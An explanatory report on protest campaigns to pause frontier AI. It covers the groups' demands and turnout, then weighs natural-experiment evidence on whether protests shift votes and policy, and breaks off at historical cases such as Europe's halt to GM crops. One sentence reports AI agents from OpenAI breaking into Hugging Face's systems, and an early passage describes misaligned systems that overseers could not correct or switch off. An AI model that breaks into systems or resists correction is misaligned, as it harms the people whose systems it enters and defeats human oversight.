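# Protest campaigns to pause frontier AI: whether they work, how they should act, and when they might do harm

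## Who is campaigning to pause frontier AI, and what do they ask for?

Since March 2023, a loose collection of groups has petitioned, marched and lobbied for a halt to the development of more powerful artificial intelligence. They target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training of their successors. Only a few companies do this work, so protesters march to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI in San Francisco, and of Google DeepMind and Meta in London. The campaigns are young and mostly small, and they differ over what exactly to demand and whether their members may break the law.

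Most campaigners use "pause" to mean a halt to training more powerful AI systems while existing ones stay in use. Companies train a system by running very large amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips until it can write, program and reason well enough to be useful. Running the finished system, for instance as a chatbot, is a separate step that can continue when training stops. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, drawing on the San Francisco Chronicle, described one group's version of a pause. People would keep their current AI tools, companies would stop training larger and more capable ones, and researchers who now work on raising capabilities would turn to narrower applications and to safety.

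A pause on training "more powerful" systems needs a rule for which training runs count, and the usual suggestion is to measure the computation each run uses. If chips kept improving throughout a long pause, companies could leap ahead on the day it ended, so the campaign group PauseAI wants the pause to cover relevant improvements in computing as well. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* also proposes a procedure for approving certain training runs, partly to answer the objection that researchers learn how to make AI safe by working on new systems. With that exception, the pause looks more like a strict licensing regime than a complete halt.

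### Why campaigners want a pause

Campaigners want a pause mainly because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is the stage beyond AGI, software far more capable than any person. Developers have no reliable way to make such a system pursue the aims they intend, which specialists call the alignment problem. If a system was more capable than its overseers and pursued different aims, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

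Campaigners worry most about AI systems becoming able to do AI research themselves, because progress could then be too fast for anyone to check. Futurism reported that Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who leads the group Stop the AI Race, said at a protest in March 2026 that self-improving AI that automates research could lead to human extinction.

Campaigners like to support their case by quoting people in the AI industry. Irreplaceable's page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which advertised a protest in October 2026, quotes several people at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. Hubinger's number is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases, and Amodei's statement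 falls well short of a call to stop. Still, the quotations make it harder to dismiss the worry as one that only outsiders hold.

Other reasons for a pause are secondary in the argument, though some protesters put them first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed treaty proposal, argues for a halt mainly because of the risk of losing control to AI. It adds that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse of powerful AI and instability between states, so people who care only about those problems could support it too.

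Some marchers have concerns other than extinction. At a London march in February 2026, a reporter for the newsletter Transformer heard about data centres and their water use more than almost anything else (*‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*). Three picture-book makers carried a flag that accused AI of theft, and speakers talked about corporate power and democratic control. Concerns seem to have been more uniform at a London march that PauseAI's British branch organised in November 2026, where the three participants whom Yeni Şafak quoted all spoke of human extinction. Three interviews are thin evidence about a crowd of hundreds, but the contrast would make sense, since the February march had several organisers with different concerns and the November one had a single organiser whose main concern is extinction.

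### The groups and their demands

The first prominent demand for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy non-profit that works on dangers from technology, rather than from a protest group. The institute published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It warned of machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, and society losing control of its technology, and it described the laboratories as locked in a race that nobody was managing.

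The signatories asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all the key actors. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to it quickly. They also asked for independent audits before training, public tracking of large pools of computing power, and money for safety research. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The Future of Life Institute quoted that sentence and replied that the point had arrived.

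The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures. The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk. No laboratory paused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter's six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the social effects of AI, and others objected that the signatories were promoting a science-fiction scenario over harms that AI was already causing. Pause campaigns have faced both criticisms ever since.

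Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and put his job as a chief executive on hold to run it. The group wants an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. PauseAI would let developers train powerful general AI systems only if they can guarantee that the systems are safe.

In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) urged individual countries to act at once, especially the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are based. But its main goal was a global pause, because it held that no country or company would give up its lead for long while others carried on. That proposal covered systems more powerful than GPT-4. More recent wording refers to "the most powerful general AI systems", which is a sensible change because OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, and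 a ban on everything above GPT-4 would have meant undoing existing work as well as halting new work. Holly Elmore, who has led PauseAI's American branch, describes the demand in her *Pause World* as an international treaty, though she would count even an agreement between the United States and China alone as an improvement.

PauseAI had branches or partners in more than 14 countries in February 2026 and in 17 by early October, according to a Guardian report that circulates as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. According to the same report, the number of new volunteers per week doubled to about 100 after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. It reached 681 in the week in September when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. PauseAI was also organising protests that week,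 but the timing suggests that most of the new volunteers joined because of alarming news.

PauseAI keeps within the law. In 2024 one of its leaders told a reporter that they were not the type of person to lead a movement that "isn't completely legal" (cited in ReadWrite, *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold*, 2024). The group soon lost some members over this rule. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, reports that Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of climate protests, met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI and found that they both wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI does not permit.

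Stop AI grew out of that disagreement in 2024 and works from Oakland, California. It wants a ban on the development of AGI, with no date or condition for lifting it. It accepts deliberate lawbreaking, and police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Civil resistance of this kind is different from violence. After someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Fortune (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that people too easily confuse groups that seek regulation or a pause with those that would destroy technology by force.

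Stop the AI Race makes a narrower request. It says the chief executive of each large laboratory "must publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major laboratory credibly does the same, as quoted in Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). The group grew out of a hunger strike that Trazzi held outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025, in support of one that Reichstadter had begun outside Anthropic. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi made an earlier version of the request, asking Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to declare that his company would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do so.

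This is a conditional pause, one that begins only when a stated condition is met. A chief executive who says "I would stop, but my rivals would overtake me" loses nothing by promising to stop if the rivals stop. Once all of them have made the promise, the condition holds for each. Committing "credibly" is difficult because every company would need some way to verify that the others had stopped, and "every other major lab" includes the Chinese ones. Hassabis was asked in January 2026 whether he would back a collective pause and answered "I think so", which is the closest any of the chief executives has come to the promise. The group's public events in March, July and September 2026 were marches and rallies, not blockades.

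Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain around the turn of 2026. In its *About Us*, the group denies being against AI and asks the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who hear from experts and whose decisions would bind the government. Pull the Plug belongs on the list with the qualification that an assembly might not choose a pause. The group calls itself non-violent and favours direct action, which means disrupting the people it opposes instead of petitioning them. Around the end of September 2026, four members interrupted a technology-industry dinner in a London hotel. The group then had about 300 members and money from an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry.

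Irreplaceable, the newest of the groups, started with the most allies. Climate activists, civil-rights leaders and national labour unions launched it in August 2026, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). It demands a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress can set rules first. Eighteen organisations partnered in its October walkout, including the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. Irreplaceable campaigns on jobs, climate and surveillance as well as extinction. It asked supporters to walk out and sign a petition, neither of which requires breaking the law.

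### How many people turn out

Attendance figures for these protests are hard to compare because organisers and reporters often count different things. For the London march of 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. The Transformer reporter also put the peak at about 300. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterwards, so it is consistent with the other two.

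The San Francisco turnout figures agree less closely. Trazzi claimed nearly 200 marchers on 21 March 2026, while Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported "dozens" at the starting point. For 11 July, the Financial Express reported about 400 and the San Francisco Chronicle "over 200". The organisers of the September rally planned to march on to City Hall and speak to local lawmakers, according to KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). In KTVU's later report, Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen people.

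| Date | Place | Organiser | Attendance, and who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Brussels, outside Microsoft's lobbying office | PauseAI | Press: five |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England, at the first AI Safety Summit | PauseAI | No figure |
| 13 May 2024 | International day before the AI summit in Seoul | PauseAI | PauseAI: 14 cities in 12 countries. ReadWrite: about 20 people in London |
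| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | Transformer: a few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | PauseAI: more than 300. Transformer: about 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug: 500 over the day |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Trazzi, the organiser: nearly 200. Republic World: dozens |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Financial Express: about 400. San Francisco Chronicle, via Hindustan Times: over 200 |
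| September 2026 | Paris, London and Berlin | PauseAI | No figure |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Torrez: about two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | KQED: about two dozen at OpenAI's office in San Francisco; no national total |
| November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Yeni Şafak: "hundreds" |

Protests in London grew from about 20 people in 2024 to several hundred in 2026. Turnout in San Francisco has not clearly grown. The two larger marches there fell on Saturdays and the two small gatherings on working days, which may explain much of the drop. But the September gathering was small even though it came less than two weeks after Coxon's warning had brought PauseAI a rush of new volunteers. The October walkout reached far more places than any earlier protest, but very few people gathered outside the best-known AI company.

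The protests continued into the winter. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) reports that 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 December. Under the heading *Let People Control AI*, Pull The Plug announced on its website a national march through central London for 5 December, with pay-what-you-can buses from elsewhere in the country.

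### Terms for judging a campaign

Marches are only one way to seek a pause. Many people who fear the same dangers prefer insider work, which means seeking influence through expert advice, private meetings and jobs in government or companies. For example, an engineer might leave an AI company to help a ministry draft safety tests and never speak to a journalist about it. The two approaches overlap, since PauseAI both marches and lobbies politicians, and eminent insiders signed the public demand in the 2023 open letter.

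Turnout and press coverage are weak evidence of what a campaign achieved. Its achievement is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign. Suppose protesters gather outside a company's office, and a week later the company postpones a new model. If its engineers had already found a security flaw and would have postponed the release anyway, the protest had no counterfactual effect on the delay. Conversely, a campaign whose demand fails may still have had an effect if it led legislators to keep a weaker safety rule that they would otherwise have dropped.

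A campaign is net-negative if its good and bad effects together leave expected outcomes worse than if it had not existed. For example, a march might win a symbolic resolution from a city council but also alarm the industry into funding a lobbying drive that defeats a national law on safety testing. The resolution would be a real victory, but the campaign would still be net-negative if the law would have passed without the march and done more good than the resolution.

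## Do protests in general change opinion, votes or policy?

Nobody has measured the counterfactual effect of a march for an AI pause. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure the effects of other protests, mostly in the United States, with mixed results. Some very large and peaceful protests seem to have won votes for politicians who shared the protesters' aims. But most big American protest waves since 2017 had little lasting effect on opinion or votes. Researchers know much less about how protests affect laws than about how they affect elections.

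### How a protest could lead to a policy

Protesters cannot pass laws themselves, so they have to change what politicians know, want or fear, and the most direct way is to inform them. Marching to slow down AI takes a day, while telling a pollster that it should slow down takes a few seconds, so politicians can learn from turnout how strongly people feel as well as how many of them there are. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann turned this idea into a formal model in the 1990s, and *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) summarises it. In the model, politicians start with a guess about what the public wants, see how many people take the trouble to protest, and revise the guess. A smaller crowd than politicians expected can therefore hurt a cause, because they will conclude that fewer people care than they had thought.

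A protest can also affect the public. Some bystanders may change their minds about the issue. Others may keep their opinion but, because the issue is in the news, think about it more often and give it more weight when they vote or act. Researchers call this weight salience. At the next election, the protest may have converted some voters or brought out supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home. Protest may also affect elections more slowly, by changing who runs. According to a review in Law & Liberty, the political scientist Daniel Gillion argues that sustained protest makes the sitting politician look vulnerable, which draws stronger challengers into the race.

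Finally, a protest can change the people who attend it. Strangers who meet at a rally can start a local group that is still lobbying and raising money two years later. If protests work mainly this way, turnout matters less than what people do afterwards.

Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested how demonstrations affect politicians in an experiment with national and regional representatives in Belgium. They showed them television news items about a demonstration and varied how many demonstrators there were and how respectable, united and committed they seemed. The representatives gave the issue more weight and moved towards the demonstrators' position when the crowd was large and when its members agreed with each other. These two features had more effect than respectability or commitment.

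Wouters and Walgrave controlled which version of the news item each politician saw, so they can be confident that the differences between versions caused the differences in the answers. But they measured what politicians said and intended just after watching a short clip, and representatives also hear from party leaders, donors and opponents before voting. The result is still discouraging for pause campaigns, which have drawn small crowds and, at the London march of February 2026, people with quite different complaints about AI.

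### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing opinion before and after a real protest may not reveal the protest's effect, because the same event can both bring out marchers and change voters' minds. If an AI system causes a serious accident in May, thousands of people march in June, and support for regulation is higher in July, the accident could explain both the march and the rise in support.

Comparing places has a similar problem, because people protest most where the cause is already popular. Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) cites a study by Muñoz and colleagues, which found that American states with more frequent climate protests had lower carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2007. The relationship held after they adjusted for how left-wing each state's residents were, and the number of environmental lobbying organisations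 made no significant difference. But people in some states care more about the environment than their general politics would predict, which could have led to both more protests and lower emissions. Pause campaigners therefore can't conclude from the study that marching works and lobbying doesn't. The fund also pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in showing that protest works.

A proper experiment would assign protests to towns at random, but nobody has run one. Researchers instead look for a natural experiment, a chance event that approximates random assignment. They usually use rain on the day of the protest, because it reduces turnout and has nothing to do with how a town was going to vote.

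Suppose two towns of 100,000 people have similar voting histories and the same chance of rain on a given April day. Activists plan a rally in each town for that day. It stays dry in one town, where 160 people attend, and rains in the other, where 80 attend. At the next election, the protesters' preferred party gets 15,000 votes in the dry town and 14,000 in the wet one. If rain affected the election only by keeping people away from the rally, the 80 extra protesters produced 1,000 extra votes, or about 12 votes per extra protester.

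A popular local candidate could account for the whole difference between two towns, but across hundreds of wet counties and hundreds of dry ones, such local accidents should largely cancel out. Researchers also have to compare each county's rain with what is normal there for the time of year. Otherwise they would partly be comparing rainy regions with dry ones, which differ in many other ways.

Two checks are useful. Rain on the day of the rally should not predict the results of earlier elections, and rain on days without a rally should not predict the later election. Researchers call the second check a placebo test, after the dummy pill in a drug trial. If rain on days without a rally also seems to change votes, something other than the protest is producing the result.

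### The Tea Party rallies of 2009

The numbers in the two-town example are close to those Madestam and colleagues found for the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Tea Party groups held rallies in 542 counties on 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, and between 440,000 and 810,000 people came. The researchers compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that had less. They adjusted for each county's usual chance of rain, population, economy and past votes. Rain on the rally day did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, as expected if the comparison was fair.

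Rain roughly halved attendance at the rallies. Eighteen months later, in October 2010, strong support for the Tea Party was about 6 percentage points higher in dry districts than in rainy ones, and averaged 12% across the sample. In the next month's congressional elections, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 points higher in dry counties, and the Republican share of votes cast was 1.55 points higher. The Democrats' vote barely changed, so the rallies probably worked more by bringing out extra Republican voters than by converting Democrats.

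Dividing the extra votes by the extra protesters gives about 12 Republican votes for each additional person at a rally, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 21. The researchers also estimate a national total of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra votes, or only about seven per protester, but they caution that a conservative reading of their data would make the total much smaller.

Even seven votes per protester seems like too many for each to have won just by persuading friends and neighbours. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked by building a movement. In 2010 dry counties had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers than the average county, and their residents gave about 14% more to the Tea Party fund that the researchers tracked. The anniversary rallies in April 2010 were about twice as large where it had been dry the year before. Local newspapers in dry areas printed more about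 the Tea Party in the week of the rallies and around a few later events, but showed no clear difference in most other weeks.

This fits poorly with the idea that protests mainly inform politicians. A politician who used the size of the crowd to judge public opinion should have allowed for the rain. The difference between wet and dry districts should also have faded as polls and later events provided better information. Instead, the difference in how members of Congress voted was, if anything, slightly larger in 2010 than in 2009.

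The election result is less secure than the attendance result. Madestam and colleagues repeated their calculations with rainfall from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, when the weather was irrelevant to the protests. Only 1% of those days produced a larger apparent effect on attendance than the original estimate, but 9% produced a larger one on the Republican vote. The evidence looks stronger when all the outcomes are taken together, since fewer than 3% of the days matched the average effect across them.

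Rain may also have made the rallies less enjoyable for those who attended, or kept reporters away. In that case, part of the effect attributed to crowd size would be due to livelier rallies or more press coverage on dry days.

### Civil rights and Black Lives Matter

Researchers who applied similar methods to protests about race got less clear results. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied the effect of black protests in the 1960s on the Democratic vote. In *Do Protests Work?* (2025), a critical review of this research, Michael Dickens points out that Wasow used two methods of very different quality.

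Wasow compared counties that had peaceful protests with counties that did not but were similar in other respects, such as the size of their black population and whether they were urban. The Democratic vote rose more in the counties with protests. Dickens gives this little weight, because the protests may have happened in places already moving towards the Democrats. Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests, and found that they reduced the Democratic share among white voters by about 5.6 points, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. His evidence that peaceful protest helped therefore comes from a weaker method than his evidence that violence backfires.

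*Weather to protest*, by Klein Teeselink and Melios, examines how the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, which followed a police officer's murder of George Floyd, affected that year's presidential election. The study used rainfall, which can keep people from protesting, and also compared how the vote changed in counties with and without protests. PsyPost reports that the Democratic share rose by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points more in counties with at least one protest. In King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact*, Klein Teeselink suggests that the protests may have decided the election.

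That claim is too strong for this evidence. Dickens found that the rainfall part of the study fails a placebo test. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, before Floyd died, appeared to affect the election almost as much as rain in the main protest period, and six of the nine placebo periods gave statistically significant results. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that wet weeks tend to follow wet weeks, so April's rain is partly a proxy for June's. They may be right, but Dickens did not trust the result enough to include it in his main estimate.

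Their comparison of counties with and without protests does not depend on rain, but counties with protests may have been changing anyway. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, cite an earlier finding by Reny and Newman that Americans' views on race became more liberal across the country after Floyd's death, and no more so in areas with more protests. Comparing counties cannot show whether people were reacting to the killing itself, and would have done so without any marches, or to marches they saw on television. In the second case, a protest in Minneapolis could have affected voters in Maine as much as those nearby.

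### Dickens's pooled estimate

Dickens looked for every natural experiment on the real-world effects of protest and found five. Three are the Tea Party, civil rights and Black Lives Matter studies. In the other two, Larreboure and González studied the 2017 Women's March, and Hungerman and Moorthy studied the environmental demonstrations of the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. For each study, the table gives the effect closest to a change in votes.

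| Protest | Chance event | Estimated effect | Dickens's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Day, 1970 | Rain | 0.9 points more support for environmental protection in later surveys | High quality; included as a stand-in for votes |
| Violent protests, 1960s | Rain | 5.6 points lower Democratic share among white voters | Medium quality; analysed separately |
| Tea Party, 2009 | Rain | 1.6 points higher Republican share | High quality; included |
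| Women's March, 2017 | A mix of weather measures | 2.5 points higher share for women candidates | Medium quality; included |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Rain | 2.7 points higher Democratic share | Excluded after the failed placebo test |

Hungerman and Moorthy's Earth Day study does best on its placebo tests. Rain on Earth Day in 1970 predicted people's attitudes to the environment in surveys from 1977 to 1993, and it predicted birth defects in the 1980s, which pollution can cause. Rain on other days predicted neither. However, the average change in attitudes was small enough to be due to chance, and the change was clear only among people who had been under 20 in 1970. Of the five pollutants they examined, only carbon monoxide showed a significant change.

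The Women's March study is less reliable. Larreboure and González found that rain did not predict who attended, so they used a statistical procedure to choose a combination of weather measures that did. Dickens saw no obvious error in this but was wary because the extra complexity makes mistakes harder to spot.

Dickens based his main estimate on the Tea Party and Women's March studies, the only ones that gave him a usable figure for the effect of each additional protester. He estimated that if an extra 1% of the population protests, the vote share of the candidates they favour rises by about 12 percentage points. The standard error is 4 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 20. But 1% is an enormous turnout. The Tea Party rallies drew about 0.16% of the population, which by the same estimate would raise vote share by roughly 2 points.

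The pooled figure is sensitive to Dickens's choices. When he added the main Black Lives Matter result, the estimate fell from 12 points to 8. He then tested for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to leave disappointing results unpublished. Five studies are too few for the standard tests, so he assumed that for each real study there was an unpublished one that found no effect. That cut the estimate to 6.4 points and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. He describes the test as deliberately harsh, but its assumption is plausible, because anyone can run a rainfall study with public weather data and election results and drop it if it finds nothing.

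Another drawback of rain is that it falls on neighbouring counties together. A single storm might cover 200 counties, and treating them as 200 separate experiments would make the results look far more certain than they are. To account for this, Madestam and colleagues grouped counties by state, allowed for the distance between them, and checked that no single state drove the result. Based on their placebo tests, Dickens thinks these corrections mostly worked but probably still understate the uncertainty somewhat.

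Neighbouring counties can also affect each other's votes. In a 2022 working paper, Klein Teeselink and Melios used a model that allows for this and reported that ordinary rainfall methods overstate the local effect of the Black Lives Matter protests about threefold. Dickens objects that campaigners want to know a protest's total effect, including any effect on the next county, so the smaller local figure may be too low for that purpose. Both points seem fair, and they leave a wide range of possible values for the effect of one protester.

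Dickens puts the chance that protests work, at least in some settings, at 90%. When readers discussed the review, he said he was less sure of his pooled results, perhaps 75%, and that much of his confidence came from other, weaker evidence. The two estimates are compatible because the pooled figure could be badly wrong even though some protests have worked, and the laboratory experiments and observational studies he left out of the calculation mostly found effects in the same direction. The 90% is the chance that protests can work at all, not the chance that a particular march for an AI pause will succeed.

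Dickens acknowledges that he had donated to PauseAI's American branch and would have preferred to find that protests work. He also says he had little experience pooling studies and did not fix his method in advance, though he published a list of the changes he made. His review gives the wrong year for the Tea Party election, 2012 instead of 2010, but uses the right figures.

### Why most protests may change very little

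Researchers tend to study famous protests, which may be the ones that worked. Gethin and Pons tried to avoid this problem by studying every major wave of protest they could identify. In a database of about 110,000 protest events in the United States between January 2017 and May 2022, they found 14 waves for which they also had survey data. The protests were about subjects including gun control, immigration, climate and a possible war with Iran. Gethin and Pons then tracked tweets, Google searches and responses to several large surveys, one of which covered about 500,000 people over 18 months.

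Attention rose sharply when a wave of protests began and returned to normal within two weeks. For almost every wave, policy views and voting intentions did not measurably change, and the surveys were large enough to rule out all but small changes. The exception was Black Lives Matter in 2020, though some of its effects disappeared when the researchers changed their method. Size does not explain the exception, because the Women's March of January 2017 was larger, with more than four million participants, and had no consistent effect on attitudes.

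Gethin and Pons later revised the paper, adding data on election results and politicians' actions, and retitled it *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*. They still find minimal effects for every wave of protests except Black Lives Matter. They suggest that this wave was different because it broke more rules than an ordinary march does, which is relevant to the dispute over disruptive tactics. They also find that protests rarely provoke a political backlash unless they turn violent. This gives a pause campaign some reassurance that a peaceful march is unlikely to put people off, even if it fails to persuade them.

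These results conflict with the natural experiments only on the Women's March. Larreboure and González found that it won votes for women candidates in 2018, while Gethin and Pons found no consistent change in attitudes or political behaviour. Both could be right if the march led some women to run for office, or some voters to support them, without changing anyone's opinions on gender equality. Larreboure and González's weather-based result could also be a fluke, given how much trouble they had finding weather that predicted attendance.

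What happened after the rallies may explain the contrast with the Tea Party. Gethin and Pons note that many recent protests formed quickly through social media and had no stable leadership or organisation. National groups backed the Tea Party, and after April 2009 its activists turned to fundraising, local meetings and elections. Surveys taken around the start of a wave would also miss some effects that take a year or two to appear, although this is a weaker explanation now that the revised paper uses election results. On balance, the 14 waves are a better guide to what an ordinary large protest achieves than the few protests that attracted their own studies.

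### From votes to laws

A pause would need legislation or an international treaty, and winning votes is only a step towards either. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, published a literature review in 2022. It was moderately confident that protest movements can shift votes by 2 to 5 points, but had low confidence that they influence policy, because the evidence was mixed.

A commenter on *Protest movements*, the group's Effective Altruism Forum post summarising its research, objected that the group had judged the strength of evidence by the number of studies supporting each conclusion, which doesn't measure the studies' quality. Dickens agreed that the group had trusted weak studies too much but thought its overall ratings were about right.

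Dickens also writes that none of the natural experiments tested for effects on policy, which is a little too strict because Madestam and colleagues looked at how members of Congress voted. They used scores from the American Conservative Union, a lobby group that grades each member on about two dozen votes a year. Members from districts where the rally was dry cast roughly one more conservative vote in 2010 than members from districts where it rained. Democratic members from the dry districts were also about 9 percentage points more likely to retire, which fits Gillion's idea that protest exposes vulnerable politicians.

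One vote in 24 is a real change in behaviour, but it would not change the result on a bill that passes by 50 votes. Congress was also already voting on taxes and spending, so representatives worried about the Tea Party could respond at once. A representative who wanted to please pause campaigners would first need a bill to vote for.

Researchers who look directly at policy have mostly found that protest has little effect. Marco Giugni's *Useless Protest?* compares the activity of the American environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements with government policy over about two decades up to 1995, and concludes that the movements had little if any effect on policy by themselves. Protest could matter only when public opinion and political allies supported it at the same time, and its effect also depended on the kind of issue. Because the study tracks protest and policy over time, it cannot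 rule out other causes as well as a rainfall study can. Gethin and Pons reached a similar result with more recent data. Of the 14 protest waves they studied, only Black Lives Matter clearly increased legislative activity.

If Giugni is right, a pause campaign probably needs both marches and insider work. A march would add little without sympathetic politicians to act on it, and they might not risk acting without some visible public demand.

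### Would the results carry over to crowds of a few hundred?

All of the natural experiments concern nationwide American protests, and even the smallest waves that Gethin and Pons studied drew tens of thousands of people or close to it. In late March 2026, an estimated 8 million people joined 3,300 "No Kings" rallies against the Trump administration, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A week earlier, at most 200 people had marched past AI companies' offices in San Francisco.

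In counties that held a Tea Party rally in 2009, average attendance was only 815, which is comparable to the biggest pause marches. But the Tea Party held hundreds of these rallies on the same day, so a newspaper or a member of Congress in almost any part of the country had one nearby. The crowds were also large relative to the local population, at around 0.24%. The 300 people who marched in London in February 2026 were about 0.003% of the city's nine million residents, a share about seventy times smaller.

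If each of those 300 marchers brought in 12 votes, as a Tea Party protester did, the march would add 3,600 votes across London. Even on that generous assumption, the votes could decide at most a very close local race, and they would matter only if some candidates supported a pause and others did not. Dickens also argues that a nationwide protest must already have fairly mainstream aims, so the studies provide little evidence about demands that most politicians regard as extreme. He thinks such demands might be more likely to backfire.

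Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American branch replied to Dickens that results like these, good or bad, should only slightly change how she works. In her view, the studies define success too narrowly. Small protests show that some people take the danger seriously enough to protest in the street, and they bring committed people together, which helps a young movement even if the march changes nothing by itself. She compared protests to persuasive writing. Everyone knows of cases where it worked, but a study of its average effect might find very little.

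Elmore's argument would be hard to disprove, since almost any protest could have some unmeasured benefit. But the Tea Party study supports the part about bringing people together, since the clearest lasting effects it found were on the number of organisers and the size of later rallies. A small campaign like PauseAI could also check this for itself. It could record who comes to a march, then compare the share still volunteering a year later with the share among people who signed up at the same time but could not attend.

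## Has public protest ever stopped or paused a technology?

Public protest has helped to stop or pause technologies, but only in some places and usually for a limited time. In the late 1990s protesters and shoppers helped to halt European Union approvals of genetically modified crops for more than five years. Opponents of nuclear power helped to end its use in Germany. The American campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze never won one, though it may have pushed President Reagan towards arms control. None of these campaigns stopped a technology worldwide, which is what most pause campaigners want for frontier AI.

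Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, searched this history for lessons for AI campaigners. Harrison was replying to the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who argues in *The Coming Wave* that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and printing, always spread in the end. Harrison thinks these are poor comparisons because individual inventors developed many of them, whereas a few rich companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Even if a technology is bound to spread eventually, people may be able to delay it, which is all that a pause requires.

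For each case, Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest added to the chance of the outcome. If Europe had a 40% chance of halting GM approvals without protest, an estimate of 30 to 50 points means protest raised the chance to between 70% and 90%.

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard test of technology for dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
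| Europe's halt to GM crop approvals | 30–50 |
| Reagan's turn towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British sunlight experiment | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, the chemicals that destroy ozone, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
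| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

The estimates are Harrison's personal judgements. Harrison spent two to four hours on most cases and 70 to 80 on GM crops, and discloses in the survey having taken part in AI protests. The first version assumed that protest had made each outcome certain, which exaggerated its effect. Harrison revised the definition after Jobst Heitzig pointed out in a comment that an event can happen without having been certain to happen. Even with these weaknesses, the ranking should worry pause campaigners, because the lowest estimates are for treaties and weapons programmes, the cases most similar to an international pause.

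### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have altered or inserted in the laboratory, for instance to help a plant resist insects. European officials welcomed them at first. Tiberghien and Papic write that departments of the European Commission, the EU's executive, had treated biotechnology as a top economic priority since the early 1980s. The EU authorised 18 GM products between 1994 and 1998, according to the Canadian government's *Chronology* of the dispute.

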